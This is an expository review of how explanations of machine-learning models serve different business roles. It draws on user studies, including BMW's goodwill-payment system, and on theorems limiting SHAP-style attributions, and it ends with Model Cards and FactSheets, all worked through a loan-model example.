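Comprehension matters to a business mainly because it affects decisions. Kaur and colleagues came close to measuring decisions when they asked the 197 survey participants how ready the income model was for deployment. About two-thirds rated it as ready, even though it still had its planted faults. Half of the participants had received charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly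 less ready for deployment.

Participants with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower readiness ratings. Two data scientists with different levels of experience could therefore give the bank opposite advice about the same model. When asked how they would persuade a customer to deploy the model, some participants said they would ask the customer to trust their judgment.

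Survey ratings do not come from real deployments, but other studies have scored actual decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) tested domain experts on real tasks. In a manufacturing task, their median error rate with an explainable AI was one-fifth of the rate with an AI that gave no explanation. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article in iStart, covers an experiment on choosing promising innovations. It reports that the AI's recommendations improved evaluators' decisions, but adding a written explanation did not help and only made them more likely to follow the recommendations, including wrong ones.

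The results may differ partly because a factory inspector can check the AI's advice against the product, while nobody can check at the time whether an innovation will succeed. Lending is more like choosing innovations, because the bank learns only later who repays. Participants in the recruitment experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues also could not see how the applicants would turn out, and explanations drew them toward inaccurate scores too.

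A convincing explanation can make people more satisfied while making their decisions worse. Suppose the loan model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 applicants. An experienced loan officer accepts all of the correct advice and overrules half of the 20 mistakes, so 90 decisions are right. If persuasive explanations stop her from overruling the model, only 80 will be right, even if she rates the system as more trustworthy.

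### Which outcomes differ between groups

| Test | People compared | Preference | Comprehension | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsan and colleagues | AI students and crowd workers | Same overall favorite, different views of numbers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Abarca and colleagues | Novices and machine-learning experts | Novices more positive, but possibly by chance | 80% to 100% completed each task; no figures by group | Not tested |
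| Bobek and colleagues | Mushroom experts and two groups of students | Experts less interested in the charts than in the data | Groups approached the slides differently; no scored test | Not tested |
| Kaur and colleagues | Data scientists with more or less experience | High confidence in the charts | Better with experience | More caution about a faulty model with experience |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Online participants with different formats | Not reported | Depended on data, task and format | Not tested |

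The clearest evidence that groups differ concerns which explanations they prefer and how they approach them. But the AI students and crowd workers both preferred the robot that explained its reasons overall, so a company could have given that robot to both groups.

There is less evidence that groups differ in comprehension. Abarca and colleagues report that 16 of the 20 participants completed the SHAP task, but not how many of the 16 were novices. The 16 could be all ten experts and six novices, which would be a reason to explain SHAP differently to novices, or eight of each, which would not. Nimmo and colleagues scored understanding, but their participants' self-rated AI experience did not predict the scores, though it varied little.

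None of these tests compared decisions made by people in different roles. The evidence on decisions shows only that explanations can help or harm a group of people doing one task. It cannot show whether an explanation that helps a data scientist would mislead a head of lending, which a company needs to know before giving both the same one.

### Students and experts as stand-ins

The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the groups consisted of product managers or business owners. AI students stood in for the people who build AI, and crowd workers for the people who use it. The mushroom experts, like a head of lending, knew their subject far better than the model's builders did. Two of them owned a business that produced mushroom cultures, but it did not use the model, and none of the 13 experts had to answer for the model's mistakes.

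Accountability could change how people read an explanation. A head of lending who will have to defend a bad loan might examine a chart more carefully than a student paid for half an hour, or might welcome a persuasive explanation that makes the decision easier to justify. Tests on students cannot show which is more likely. Product managers are even harder to represent, because much of their work is explaining to others what they have understood, and none of these tests had participants explain a model to someone else and then checked what that person learned.

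Even research about managers sometimes recruits other people in their place. *The Impact of Explanatory Strategies on Employee Trust in Algorithmic Forecasts* describes an experiment, planned for March 2025, about managers who seek reassurance from their superiors before they rely on an AI forecast, but it was to use crowd workers as participants. An experiment with only real managers could show which explanation works best for them, but not whether data scientists would need a different one.

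Ehsan and colleagues cite a study that observed business and technical staff at work. Business analysts treated an AI system's accuracy score as a measure of how good the system was overall, while data scientists thought about the types of error behind it. A loan model that is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants is 90% accurate, whether its 100 errors are mostly rejected applicants who would have repaid or mostly approved applicants who defaulted. A head of lending who read the score as the analysts did would see no difference between the two cases, although the second could cost the bank far more.

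## Workplace projects that chose explanations with their users

A project at the carmaker BMW surveyed some of the people missing from those tests, including managers who answer for a model's results, staff who maintain the model and staff who act on its advice. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single text explanation suited them all. This is some of the best evidence that one explanation can serve several roles. In similar projects in recruitment and health care, however, different groups wanted different things.

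### Goodwill payments

When a car needs a repair that its warranty does not cover, the manufacturer may still pay some or all of the bill to keep the customer loyal, which the car industry calls goodwill. Dealers send BMW requests on behalf of their customers, and BMW has no legal duty to pay. Fixed rules handle the simpler requests. In an earlier dataset of 688,879 requests, the rules settled 51% and human assessors decided the rest, choosing a share of the cost to cover, from 0% to 100%.

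BMW had a machine-learning model that learned from assessors' past decisions to recommend a share, in steps of 10 percentage points. It matched those decisions closely, but nobody could understand the model as a whole, and staff were reluctant to use it. Business experts could not check whether it followed the company's goodwill policy, and assessors who disagreed with a recommendation could not see why it was made. The recommendations also can't be compared with a correct answer, because BMW sees only how a customer reacts to the payment it made, not how that customer would have reacted to a different one.

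Haas and colleagues wanted the assessor and the model to judge each request independently. If the two differed, the assessor would read an explanation and then decide whether to change the decision.

### The six phases

The team followed a process with six phases, which a company can repeat as it learns more:

1. Identify the people with a stake in the system and group them.
2. Choose explanation methods.
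3. Design how to present the explanations.
4. Build the software.
5. Test the explanations technically.
6. Ask the stakeholders to evaluate them.

The team grouped people using the categories of Hong and colleagues. Assessors were the model's consumers, and IT specialists were its builders. The breakers were a mixed group of business specialists at headquarters and in national sales companies, internal auditors, and managers responsible for the quality and cost of the process. A business owner would be a breaker, and nobody had quite the job of a product manager. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that needs may have differed among the breakers and that a finer division would have been better.

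To choose a method, the team surveyed 36 people in one national market where BMW planned to introduce the system: 16 consumers, 12 builders and 8 breakers. They rated the usefulness of feature attributions, rules, counterfactuals and prototypes, which are past cases that represent many similar ones. The median answer was "agree", except that builders and breakers "strongly" agreed that local feature attribution was useful. Consumers' ratings of it differed significantly from the other groups' ratings, so the assessors, who would use the explanations most, were less enthusiastic about the method the team later chose. Haas and colleagues suspect that many participants did not fully understand how the methods differed.

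The team then used SHAP to calculate attributions and designed four ways to present them.

| Design | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain text | The features that most raised and most lowered the payment, in two lists, with the recommendation |
| Text with decision logic | Similar lists, plus a comparison of the recommendation with what the dealer requested |
| Force plot | Red and blue arrows showing how far each feature pushed the recommendation up or down |
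| Decision plot with text | Descriptions of the features in order of importance, beside a line that tracks their effect on the recommendation |

Suppose a dealer asks BMW to pay 80% of the cost of parts. The text with decision logic might list regular servicing in favor of the request and high mileage against it, and state that the model recommends 60%. A reader would need one of the plots to see how much each feature contributed.

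Each explanation took up to 25 seconds to compute, which was acceptable because assessors usually open a request some time after it arrives. The team put the explanations in a separate dashboard so that different groups could look at different cases. Assessors would mostly open pending requests, and auditors might go back to old ones.

For the technical evaluation, the team made very small changes to 100 requests, such as altering the car's age by a month. The recommendation and the two most important features hardly ever changed, but the top five features changed in 47% of the explanations for labor costs and 53% of those for parts. A reader can therefore rely more on the first two features than on the fourth or fifth. The team also checked faithfulness by replacing features with random values, starting with the most important. The model's error rose steadily and then leveled off, as it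 should if the attributions identify the features the model relies on.

Twenty-three people answered the final survey: 11 consumers, 6 builders and 6 breakers. More of them chose the text with decision logic as their favorite than any other design. The median participant agreed that the explanation had increased their trust in the system, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them finish their task faster.

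These results surprised the researchers. They had expected people to like rules, since the department already used them. They now suspect that years of experience with an overgrown rule system had put people off. The researchers had also expected managers, business specialists and auditors to want a global view of the model, but report that people generally preferred to look at specific cases and draw conclusions from those.

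### How many people chose the winning text?

Haas and colleagues call the preference for this text "very strong". They support this with confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true share of people who prefer it: 30.71% to 69.29% for all participants and 39.22% to 89.67% for consumers. Both lie above 25%, the share each of four designs would get if people chose at random.

The paper describes these as Wald intervals, which have the observed share at their center. The centers here are 50% and 64.4%, and neither is possible with the stated number of participants. Half of 23 people is 11.5, and 64.4% of 11 people is about 7.1. The figures do fit an adjusted version of the Wald interval, which moves the center toward 50% because the ordinary version is unreliable in small samples. If x out of n people choose a design, the adjusted interval is

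p ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / (n + 3.84) ], where p = (x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

The calculated interval is 30.7% to 69.3% for 11 of 22 people and 39.2% to 89.7% for 7 of 10 consumers. Both match the published intervals to within about 0.01 percentage points before rounding, so one consumer probably did not answer the question.

If so, only 4 of the 12 builders and breakers chose the winning text, compared with the 3 expected from random choice. The overall preference would then have come mainly from the assessors. This is consistent with the paper's tests, which found a significant preference among consumers and in the whole sample, but not among builders or breakers separately.

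### Did the groups agree?

Haas and colleagues conclude from a Kruskal-Wallis test that all the groups found the text understandable and helpful and trusted the system more because of it. The test ranks everyone's answers together and checks whether the groups' ranks differ more than chance would easily produce. The differences were not significant, but with groups of 11, 6 and 6, the test could easily have missed a large one. For example, when participants chose between designs, 70% of consumers and 33% of the others picked the winning text, on the reconstructed figures, and even that gap is not significant (p is about 0.20 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). To show that the groups agreed, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then survey enough people to rule out one that large.

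The median answers are better evidence of a favorable reception, but they record only what people said about their trust. Nobody compared assessors' decisions with and without the explanations. Someone who follows a recommendation "because of the explanation" could also be following a poor one, and Haas and colleagues suggest monitoring the process for signs that assessors rely on the model too much. They believe that involving staff in the design also improved attitudes, so the explanation text may not account for all of the improvement. BMW funded the work and employed two of the five researchers, and 12 builders responded to the first survey but only 6 to the second.

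The reported preference for specific cases rests on limited evidence. All four designs in the final survey explained single recommendations, so respondents could not choose a global explanation. In the earlier survey, builders and breakers rated local attributions one step higher than global ones, while consumers' median answer was the same for both. All groups still agreed that global explanations were useful. A company could reasonably conclude that its managers want to see individual cases, but not that they can do without an overview.

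Perhaps the most important limit is that everyone evaluated explanations for the same task at the same stage, before the system was introduced in their market. The statement "I could finish my task faster" has an obvious meaning for an assessor, who decides requests, but is less clear for an IT specialist, who maintains the system, or an auditor, who checks that payments follow policy. Some IT specialists and auditors may have answered as if they were assessors. If so, the survey shows that people in different roles like the same explanation when they imagine doing the assessor's job.

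The surveys also left out the dealers and customers. Haas and colleagues thought counterfactuals would appeal to these groups because they could show them how to get the largest possible payment. BMW would probably not want its assessors' explanation used that way.

### One job match, three points of view

A job recommender is a system that matches job seekers with vacancies. Candidates use a match to decide whether to apply, recruiters to decide whether to propose it to both sides, and companies to decide whom to consider. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, interviewed two people from each of these groups, whom they found with the help of the employment agency Randstad. Each person gave three interviews of about an hour, one for each kind of explanation:

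- a network diagram, with lines linking the candidate to the vacancy through related jobs and people
- a text, which ChatGPT wrote by summarizing the diagram
- a bar chart of the items that had influenced the match most

The interviewers checked whether participants could interpret each explanation and asked what they would add or remove. Candidates preferred a short text that let them find the salary, travel distance and minimum requirements immediately. Recruiters also preferred text. One welcomed a long explanation because it would provide things to talk about on the phone, while the other thought three short paragraphs would be enough. The company representatives preferred a simplified version of the diagram. One had read the text four times before understanding the connection that was clear at once in the diagram.

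All three groups disliked the bar chart, whose scores for individual vacancies and candidates meant nothing to them. They suggested different improvements. Candidates wanted to see which of their skills had counted. Recruiters wanted a ranked list of the best matches. Company representatives wanted to confirm that the model had ignored details irrelevant to the job. Each suggestion would help the group with a decision it makes, so these differences are more persuasive evidence that the groups need different explanations than a preference for text or diagrams alone would be.

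Two people are too few to represent a role, as the recruiters' disagreement shows. The groups also did not all judge the same material, because the model produced one explanation for the candidate's side of a match and a more abstract one for the company's. Schellingerhout and colleagues say company representatives struggled with the text because it was more abstract, so these representatives might also have preferred text if they had received the candidates' version. Knowledge of AI does not explain the results, since one candidate knew a lot about it and still preferred text, while neither company representative had a strong background in it. The researchers think experience with charts mattered more.

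The groups all wanted to grasp the main point quickly, with details available if they needed them. Candidates and recruiters also wanted to look at the vacancy themselves before accepting the system's judgment.

A follow-up experiment casts doubt on whether meeting these preferences improves decisions. In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024), ten people from each group twice chose the best option from a list, once with real explanations from the model and once with random ones. They rated the real explanations slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they chose the correct option less often with the real explanations. Recruiters often decide which matches count as correct in this kind of data, so a lower score does not prove that the choices were worse. Still, the real explanations probably did not help much, since people rated them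 barely higher than random ones.

### Clinicians, patients and developers

Explanation needs also differ in health care. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Do stakeholder needs differ?*, used scenarios to find out what clinicians and patients wanted explained in a health-management system, then designed a separate interface for each group. The groups wanted explanations for different reasons, so their requirements differed. Their design choices and comments supported having two interfaces. As at BMW, the evidence concerns which designs users preferred, not how well they understood the explanations.

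People who design a system together can still want different explanations of it. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed 112 developers and clinicians jointly designing a system to support clinical decisions. The developers wanted to be able to interpret the model, while the clinicians wanted to know whether its output was clinically plausible.

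### Shared tasks and separate decisions

| Project | What people used, or would use, the explanation for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | All groups judged explanations of single payment recommendations | One text came first overall, mainly because of the assessors |
| Schellingerhout and colleagues | Candidates choose jobs, recruiters persuade both sides, companies choose candidates | Short text, fuller text and a diagram |
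| Kim and colleagues | Clinicians provide care, patients look after their own health | A separate interface for each group |
| Bienefeld and colleagues | Developers improve the system, clinicians decide whether to act on its output | Conflicting goals for the explanation |

These projects suggest that a single explanation may suit people who share a task, while those who make separate decisions may be better served by separate explanations. This would also explain why Hoffman and colleagues found common needs among people with different job titles. But it is an inference from a handful of cases, and none of the projects set out to test it.

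Other differences between the projects could have produced the same pattern. BMW's participants worked for one company and knew its vocabulary, whereas candidates, recruiters and hiring managers come from different organizations, and patients don't share a clinician's training. BMW's staff also chose among four versions of the same attributions, which left them little room to disagree, while the people in the recruitment study could ask for anything. In an open interview, a BMW auditor might have asked for total payments by dealer, which none of the four designs included.

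One project in intensive care also fits the pattern less well. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* describes a system that advises nurses and physicians on ventilator settings. Both groups were meant to use the same system for the same patients, but the nurses wanted less detail than the physicians and preferred simple information, such as how certain the output was and whether the case was unusual. Both groups were content with a main screen that gave a short explanation. The physicians were also satisfied with a second level of detail, but the nurses doubted they would use it. Sharing a task may therefore lead people to accept the same basic explanation, even if they want different amounts of detail. Alternatively, nurses and physicians may be responsible for different parts of the decision, in which case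 they did not fully share the task.

The shared-task reading implies that the bank's data scientist, product manager and head of lending could all use one short text when they meet to discuss a disputed refusal, but would need other evidence for the decisions they make separately.

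## What one explanation method can and cannot answer

A short text based on SHAP values might be enough for a meeting about one disputed loan refusal. But people at the software company and the bank also make decisions separately, and SHAP values often leave out information they need for those decisions. A better chart or clearer wording cannot supply that missing information.

### Two models with the same attributions

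Suppose the company has trained two candidate models. Model A is the loan model from the earlier example. Model B gives the same risks as Model A for the applicant and the reference applicant, but different risks for the two combinations in between.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference debt and income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Applicant's debt, reference income | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Applicant's income, reference debt | 0.24 | 0.26 |
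| Applicant's debt and income | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value of debt | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Shapley value of income | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Model B, debt adds 0.14 and income adds 0.06 in either order, so the averages match those of Model A.

Suppose also that the bank has lowered its cut-off and now refuses anyone with a risk above 0.25. It refuses this applicant under either model, and the applicant asks what to change. If the applicant brought debt down to the reference level, Model A would estimate the risk at 0.24 and the bank would approve the loan, but Model B would estimate it at 0.26 and the bank would refuse again. A loan officer who had only the attributions could not tell which would happen. The data scientist would also miss that the effects of debt and income reinforce each other in Model A but only add up in Model B.

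For two features, the Shapley value of debt is

φ_debt = ½ × [ v(debt) − v(neither) + v(both) − v(income) ]

where v(debt) is the prediction with the applicant's debt and the reference income, and so on. Both models have the same v(neither) and v(both), so the value depends only on the gap between v(debt) and v(income), which is 0.08 in each. Adding the same amount to v(debt) and v(income) changes neither attribution. The applicant's risk after reducing debt could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.92, with the attributions still at 0.14 and 0.06. With ten features, SHAP condenses the predictions for 1,024 combinations into ten numbers.

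*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that a feature can also have a large weight in a prediction without affecting the decision. In Model B, debt accounts for 70% of the rise in risk, but bringing it to the reference level does not reverse the refusal. Counterfactuals are better suited to explaining what would change a decision. Martens and colleagues contrast a SHAP list of 100 features with a counterfactual showing that $200 more income would have changed the decision.

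Counterfactuals also leave things out. In another of their examples, a lender tells an applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a smaller loan would have led to approval, but does not mention that being male would also have done so. The applicant has received a true counterfactual, but a model validator checking for discrimination needs the one the lender left out.

### What else the attributions leave out

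Several of the questions that people ask about a model concern things that no attribution contains.

| Missing information | Who asks for it | What they use it to decide | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates, overall and by group | Product manager | What to promise the bank | Tests on past applicants whose outcomes are known |
| Training data | The bank's credit experts, model validator | Whether the model suits this bank's customers and meets its policies | A description of the data's sources, dates and gaps |
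| Drift (change in the data or outcomes since training) | Data scientist, monitoring staff | Whether to retrain the model | Recent predictions compared with recent repayments |
| Cost of moving the cut-off | Head of lending | Where to set it | Profit and loss figures, and the number of applicants near the cut-off |

Attributions divide up a prediction whether or not it is right. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) demonstrates this with software that fits formulas to data and then explains them in words. On one artificial dataset, some formulas accounted for as little as 12% of the variation, yet 90% of the attempts to explain them described them accurately. A product manager could likewise receive a faithful explanation of a model that is not good enough to sell.

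Drift can be invisible for the same reason. If the bank keeps using the same model, an applicant with the same debt and income will get the same score of 0.40 and the same attributions in March and June. Meanwhile, a recession might have raised the actual default rate among such borrowers from 40% to 55%.

The head of lending's question depends on money. If a repaid loan earns the bank G and a defaulted loan costs it L, approving an applicant with risk p pays on average when

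(1 − p) × G > p × L, or equivalently p < G / (G + L)

With G at $1,000 and L at $3,000, the best cut-off is 0.25. If the bank recovered more from defaulters and L fell to $2,000, the best cut-off would rise to 0.33, provided the model's risk estimates are accurate, but every applicant's attributions would stay the same.

Attributions also describe the model rather than the borrowers. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The model may use debt as a sign of another problem, such as unstable work. If so, a bank that paid for debt counseling because debt had the largest attribution might see customers' scores improve without any fall in defaults.

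### Guessing how the model would respond

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that pairs like models A and B are easy to find for flexible models. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases. A method is linear if, when the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own effect would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which is often used with neural networks.

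Suppose a loan officer uses an attribution to decide whether the risk rises or falls as debt increases a little from the applicant's current level. Two numbers measure the officer's success. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting "it rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when it is false. Each is for the model on which the officer does worst. The theorem is that, for any way of reading the attribution,

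specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which also adds up to 1.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously in a range around the applicant's value, with some comparison cases outside that range. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but models that multiply each feature by a fixed weight do not. The proof constructs one model in which risk rises with debt and another in which it falls, then adjusts each far from the applicant until their attributions are equal. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model produced it.

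This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to guess whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, did much better on some tasks with tabular data, but no method did well on images.

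The experiment on raising or lowering a feature tests a rather naive reading of SHAP. An applicant whose debt is below average can get a negative attribution for debt even if more debt always raises the risk, so the sign alone does not show which direction helps. A careful user would first compare the applicant's debt with the average, which would work in a simple model. With a flexible model, the theorem applies even to careful users, because it covers every way of reading the attribution.

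Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model to answer it. One run with the applicant's income and the reference debt answers the applicant's question. Broader questions take more runs. They estimate that, if the output cannot change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Those runs are cheap for a small loan model on the company's own computers, but could be expensive with a rented language model.

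### An explanation is accurate only within a certain range

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, all fit a simple model to the complex one in some neighborhood of the case being explained. They differ in which neighborhood they use and how they measure the error.

No explanation of this kind is best everywhere. Let d be the largest error that the best simple model makes in approximating the complex model. Han and colleagues prove that any explanation that is accurate in one neighborhood has an error of at least d in another.

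For example, suppose the risk a model predicts does not depend on debt up to $10,000, then rises by 0.02 for every extra $1,000 up to $20,000. A straight line fitted to debts between $2,000 and $8,000 matches the model perfectly and gives debt no weight, but at $20,000 it is too low by 0.20. The best single line for the whole range is still off by as much as 0.05, so d is 0.05. A loan officer discussing a small change to a $5,000 debt could safely rely on the first line, but a head of lending who plans to accept customers with much larger debts could not.

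The theorem does not show that an explanation is poor where people use it, because the neighborhood with the large error may contain no real applicants. And if the model is simple enough, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

### When methods disagree

Occlusion, another of the eight methods, replaces one feature at a time with its reference value and records how far the prediction falls. For Model A it gives 0.16 for debt and 0.08 for income, compared with SHAP's 0.14 and 0.06. For Model B both methods give 0.14 and 0.06. Occlusion can therefore be used to distinguish the two models and to answer the applicant's question, since 0.40 − 0.16 is 0.24. But its figures for Model A add up to 0.24, although the applicant's risk is only 0.20 above the reference. This would annoy the kind of business user who complained that LIME's percentages did not add up. Both methods' figures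 for Model A are correct, but they measure different things.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods, so they said methods disagreed when they picked different top features, ranked features differently or gave a feature opposite signs.

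The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, records seven features for each of several thousand criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. The methods looked more consistent when compared only by how many of their top five features they shared, but any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on news text. But on images, LIME and SHAP agreed on about 95% of the most important regions.

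A separate group of 25 researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations. Fourteen had faced such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favorite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two suggested measuring something like faithfulness. The sample is small, but what a product manager hears about a model may depend on which method the data scientist prefers.

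In a credit-risk example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features for the model as a whole. But LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank shown LIME's ranking might review its policy on tenants, but probably would not if shown SHAP's.

It is not always clear why two explanation methods disagree. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME reacted differently when a model received age in bands instead of exact years. The two methods define importance differently, and LIME also fits a straight line to a model whose output now changes in steps. LIME's results also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's from one run to the next. The experiment could not separate these causes. If the methods disagree because they define importance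 differently, people should choose the one that fits their question, but if the cause is random variation, they should rerun the method with more samples.

### Short explanations and faithful ones

Recent theorems limit how far a better method could go toward producing one explanation that is both short enough for the head of lending and faithful enough for the data scientist.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Any explanation much simpler than the model must then give a different output for at least one input. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, its program would reproduce the model and be shorter than the shortest program that can, which is a contradiction. The theorem treats an explanation as a complete substitute for the model, like the decision tree that imitated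 the European Central Bank's error detector. It does not show how large the differences are or whether they affect any real case.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the trade-off. Leaving out constants and small terms, they prove that

average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task

If a task is complex and the model performs well, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. Such an explanation would let a computer calculate the model's behavior to any precision. A task is complex if the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input is long on average. A model performs well if its average surprise is low, which happens when it gives high probability to the correct outputs. Nobody can take in a very long explanation, so Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only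 the parts of a model's behavior that matter for the application.

Suzuki and Wang's inequality is relevant mainly to systems that write text or generate images. A loan model predicts only whether a borrower will default. Describing a yes or no takes almost no information, so the right-hand side is tiny and the inequality sets no real limit. The inequality also covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful ones to future work. Experiments suggest that the trade-off can be mild for simple models. *Evolving Explanations* found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a formula's complexity and the amount of explanation it needed, although the formulas were all fairly small.

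*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) has the result closest to the bank's situation. It defines an explanation as informative if it lets the reader rule out some way the model might treat other cases that the prediction alone does not rule out. If the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, no finite number of SHAP values is informative. They become informative if the reader also knows a limit on the tree's depth. The same is true of rules with less than perfect precision. The nearest counterfactual is informative because every closer case must get the same decision as the applicant, but most software cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest one.

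This definition is strict because it counts only what a reader can conclude with certainty, and a reader may be content with what is probable. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations are useful for debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. The same SHAP values could therefore give a data scientist useful clues and still be inadequate for a loan officer who has to tell an applicant what would change the decision. Günther and colleagues also point out that changing how an explanation is presented cannot add information it lacks, which seriously limits any arrangement in which one method's output is adapted for each role.

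Retraining may also change which features a model relies on, even if its accuracy stays the same. Debt and monthly repayments usually rise together, so one version may rely on debt and the next on repayments. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features overlap like this, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next and complete. It proposes a partial ranking, which would leave debt and repayments unranked relative to each other. A product manager who used one could avoid telling the bank after every retraining that the most important factor had changed.

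### What these results leave possible

A single method can still be enough for a narrow task. If the bank only needs to tell refused applicants what would lead to approval, it can rely on software that searches for changes those applicants can make, such as the method of Ustun and colleagues. This software would not help the head of lending set the cut-off, which is a separate task.

The bank could also use a model that people can read directly. If the loan officer knows that Model B only adds up separate effects, they can subtract debt's 0.14 from 0.40 and get the correct answer, 0.26. The same subtraction gives the wrong answer for Model A, whose effects are not separate. The two models have identical attributions, but the officer can rely on Model B's for this question because they know its structure. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) says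 readable models are often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data. It describes additive models and models that base each prediction on similar past cases, which many doctors and lawyers already use to check their judgments.

The loss in accuracy may be small. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be readable, matched XGBoost, a popular but opaque type of model, on two datasets and came slightly below it on three others. The best choice varies with the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. The two that usually predicted quantities best were explainable boosting machines, which mostly add up a curve for each feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Results were less predictable for classification tasks, such as predicting default, so the company would have to test several methods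 on the bank's own data.

A readable model removes the doubt about whether an explanation is faithful, but reading it will not show how often the model is wrong, whether its training data resemble the bank's customers or what a default costs. To answer those questions, the company needs several kinds of evidence, which it could keep in one shared record. In the Model A example, the data scientist can use the four predictions to calculate the SHAP values, the occlusion figures and the effect of reducing debt, but cannot recover the predictions from the SHAP values, so a record that stored only the SHAP values could not answer the applicant's question.

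## Documents and interfaces that serve several roles

To keep a shared record, a company must first decide who writes each part, who keeps it up to date and what each reader sees. The simplest arrangement is one document for everybody. In other designs, each role has its own template, screen or way of querying the record.

### Model Cards

A Model Card is a one- or two-page summary that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed nine sections, including the model's intended use, unsuitable uses, training data and test results, with the results broken down by group and condition. The paper's example card for a smile-detection model shows that, when the model classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often about older men than about other groups. A single error rate would hide this, just as the loan model's 10% error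 rate hides the 25% rate for seasonal workers.

The proposal lists seven kinds of reader for the same card, including software developers, policymakers, organizations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by its outputs. It also suggests that a digital card could have a slider for the decision threshold. This would help business owners in particular, since a head of lending, for example, could move the threshold and watch the error rates change. Mitchell and colleagues explain what each kind of reader might gain, but leave the study of how readers use the cards to future work.

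Whoever releases the model writes the card, so its accuracy depends on the writer's integrity, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend outside audits as well. They also accept that a company may keep its training methods and some details of its data private. A card needs revising with every release. In their second example, version 1 of a model that scores how toxic comments are performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5 did much better, so the old card would badly mislead readers about the new model.

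### FactSheets and the people who fill them in

IBM researchers doubted that one template could suit every reader. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a FactSheet as a collection of facts about how a model, or a service built from several models, was developed and deployed. Different people add facts as the project advances, and the company designs separate templates for different audiences.

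| Who supplies the facts | Stage | What they supply | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Before building | Purpose, measures of success, limits on bias, suitable data | Data scientist, model validator, operations engineer |
| Data scientist | Building | Choice of data, features and algorithm, test results | Model validator |
| Model validator | Before deployment | Results of independent tests | Whoever approves deployment |
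| Operations engineer | Deployment and monitoring | Performance in use, against the business owner's measures | Business owner, data scientist |

The business owner therefore writes the first entries and reads some of the last. If the head of lending never defines success, the operations engineer has nothing to compare the live results with. This scheme does not include the product manager, although somebody in that job would probably have to turn the facts into promises to the client.

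The method has seven steps, which a small FactSheets team carries out:

1. Interview the people who will read the FactSheet about their work and decisions.
2. Interview the people who will supply the facts.
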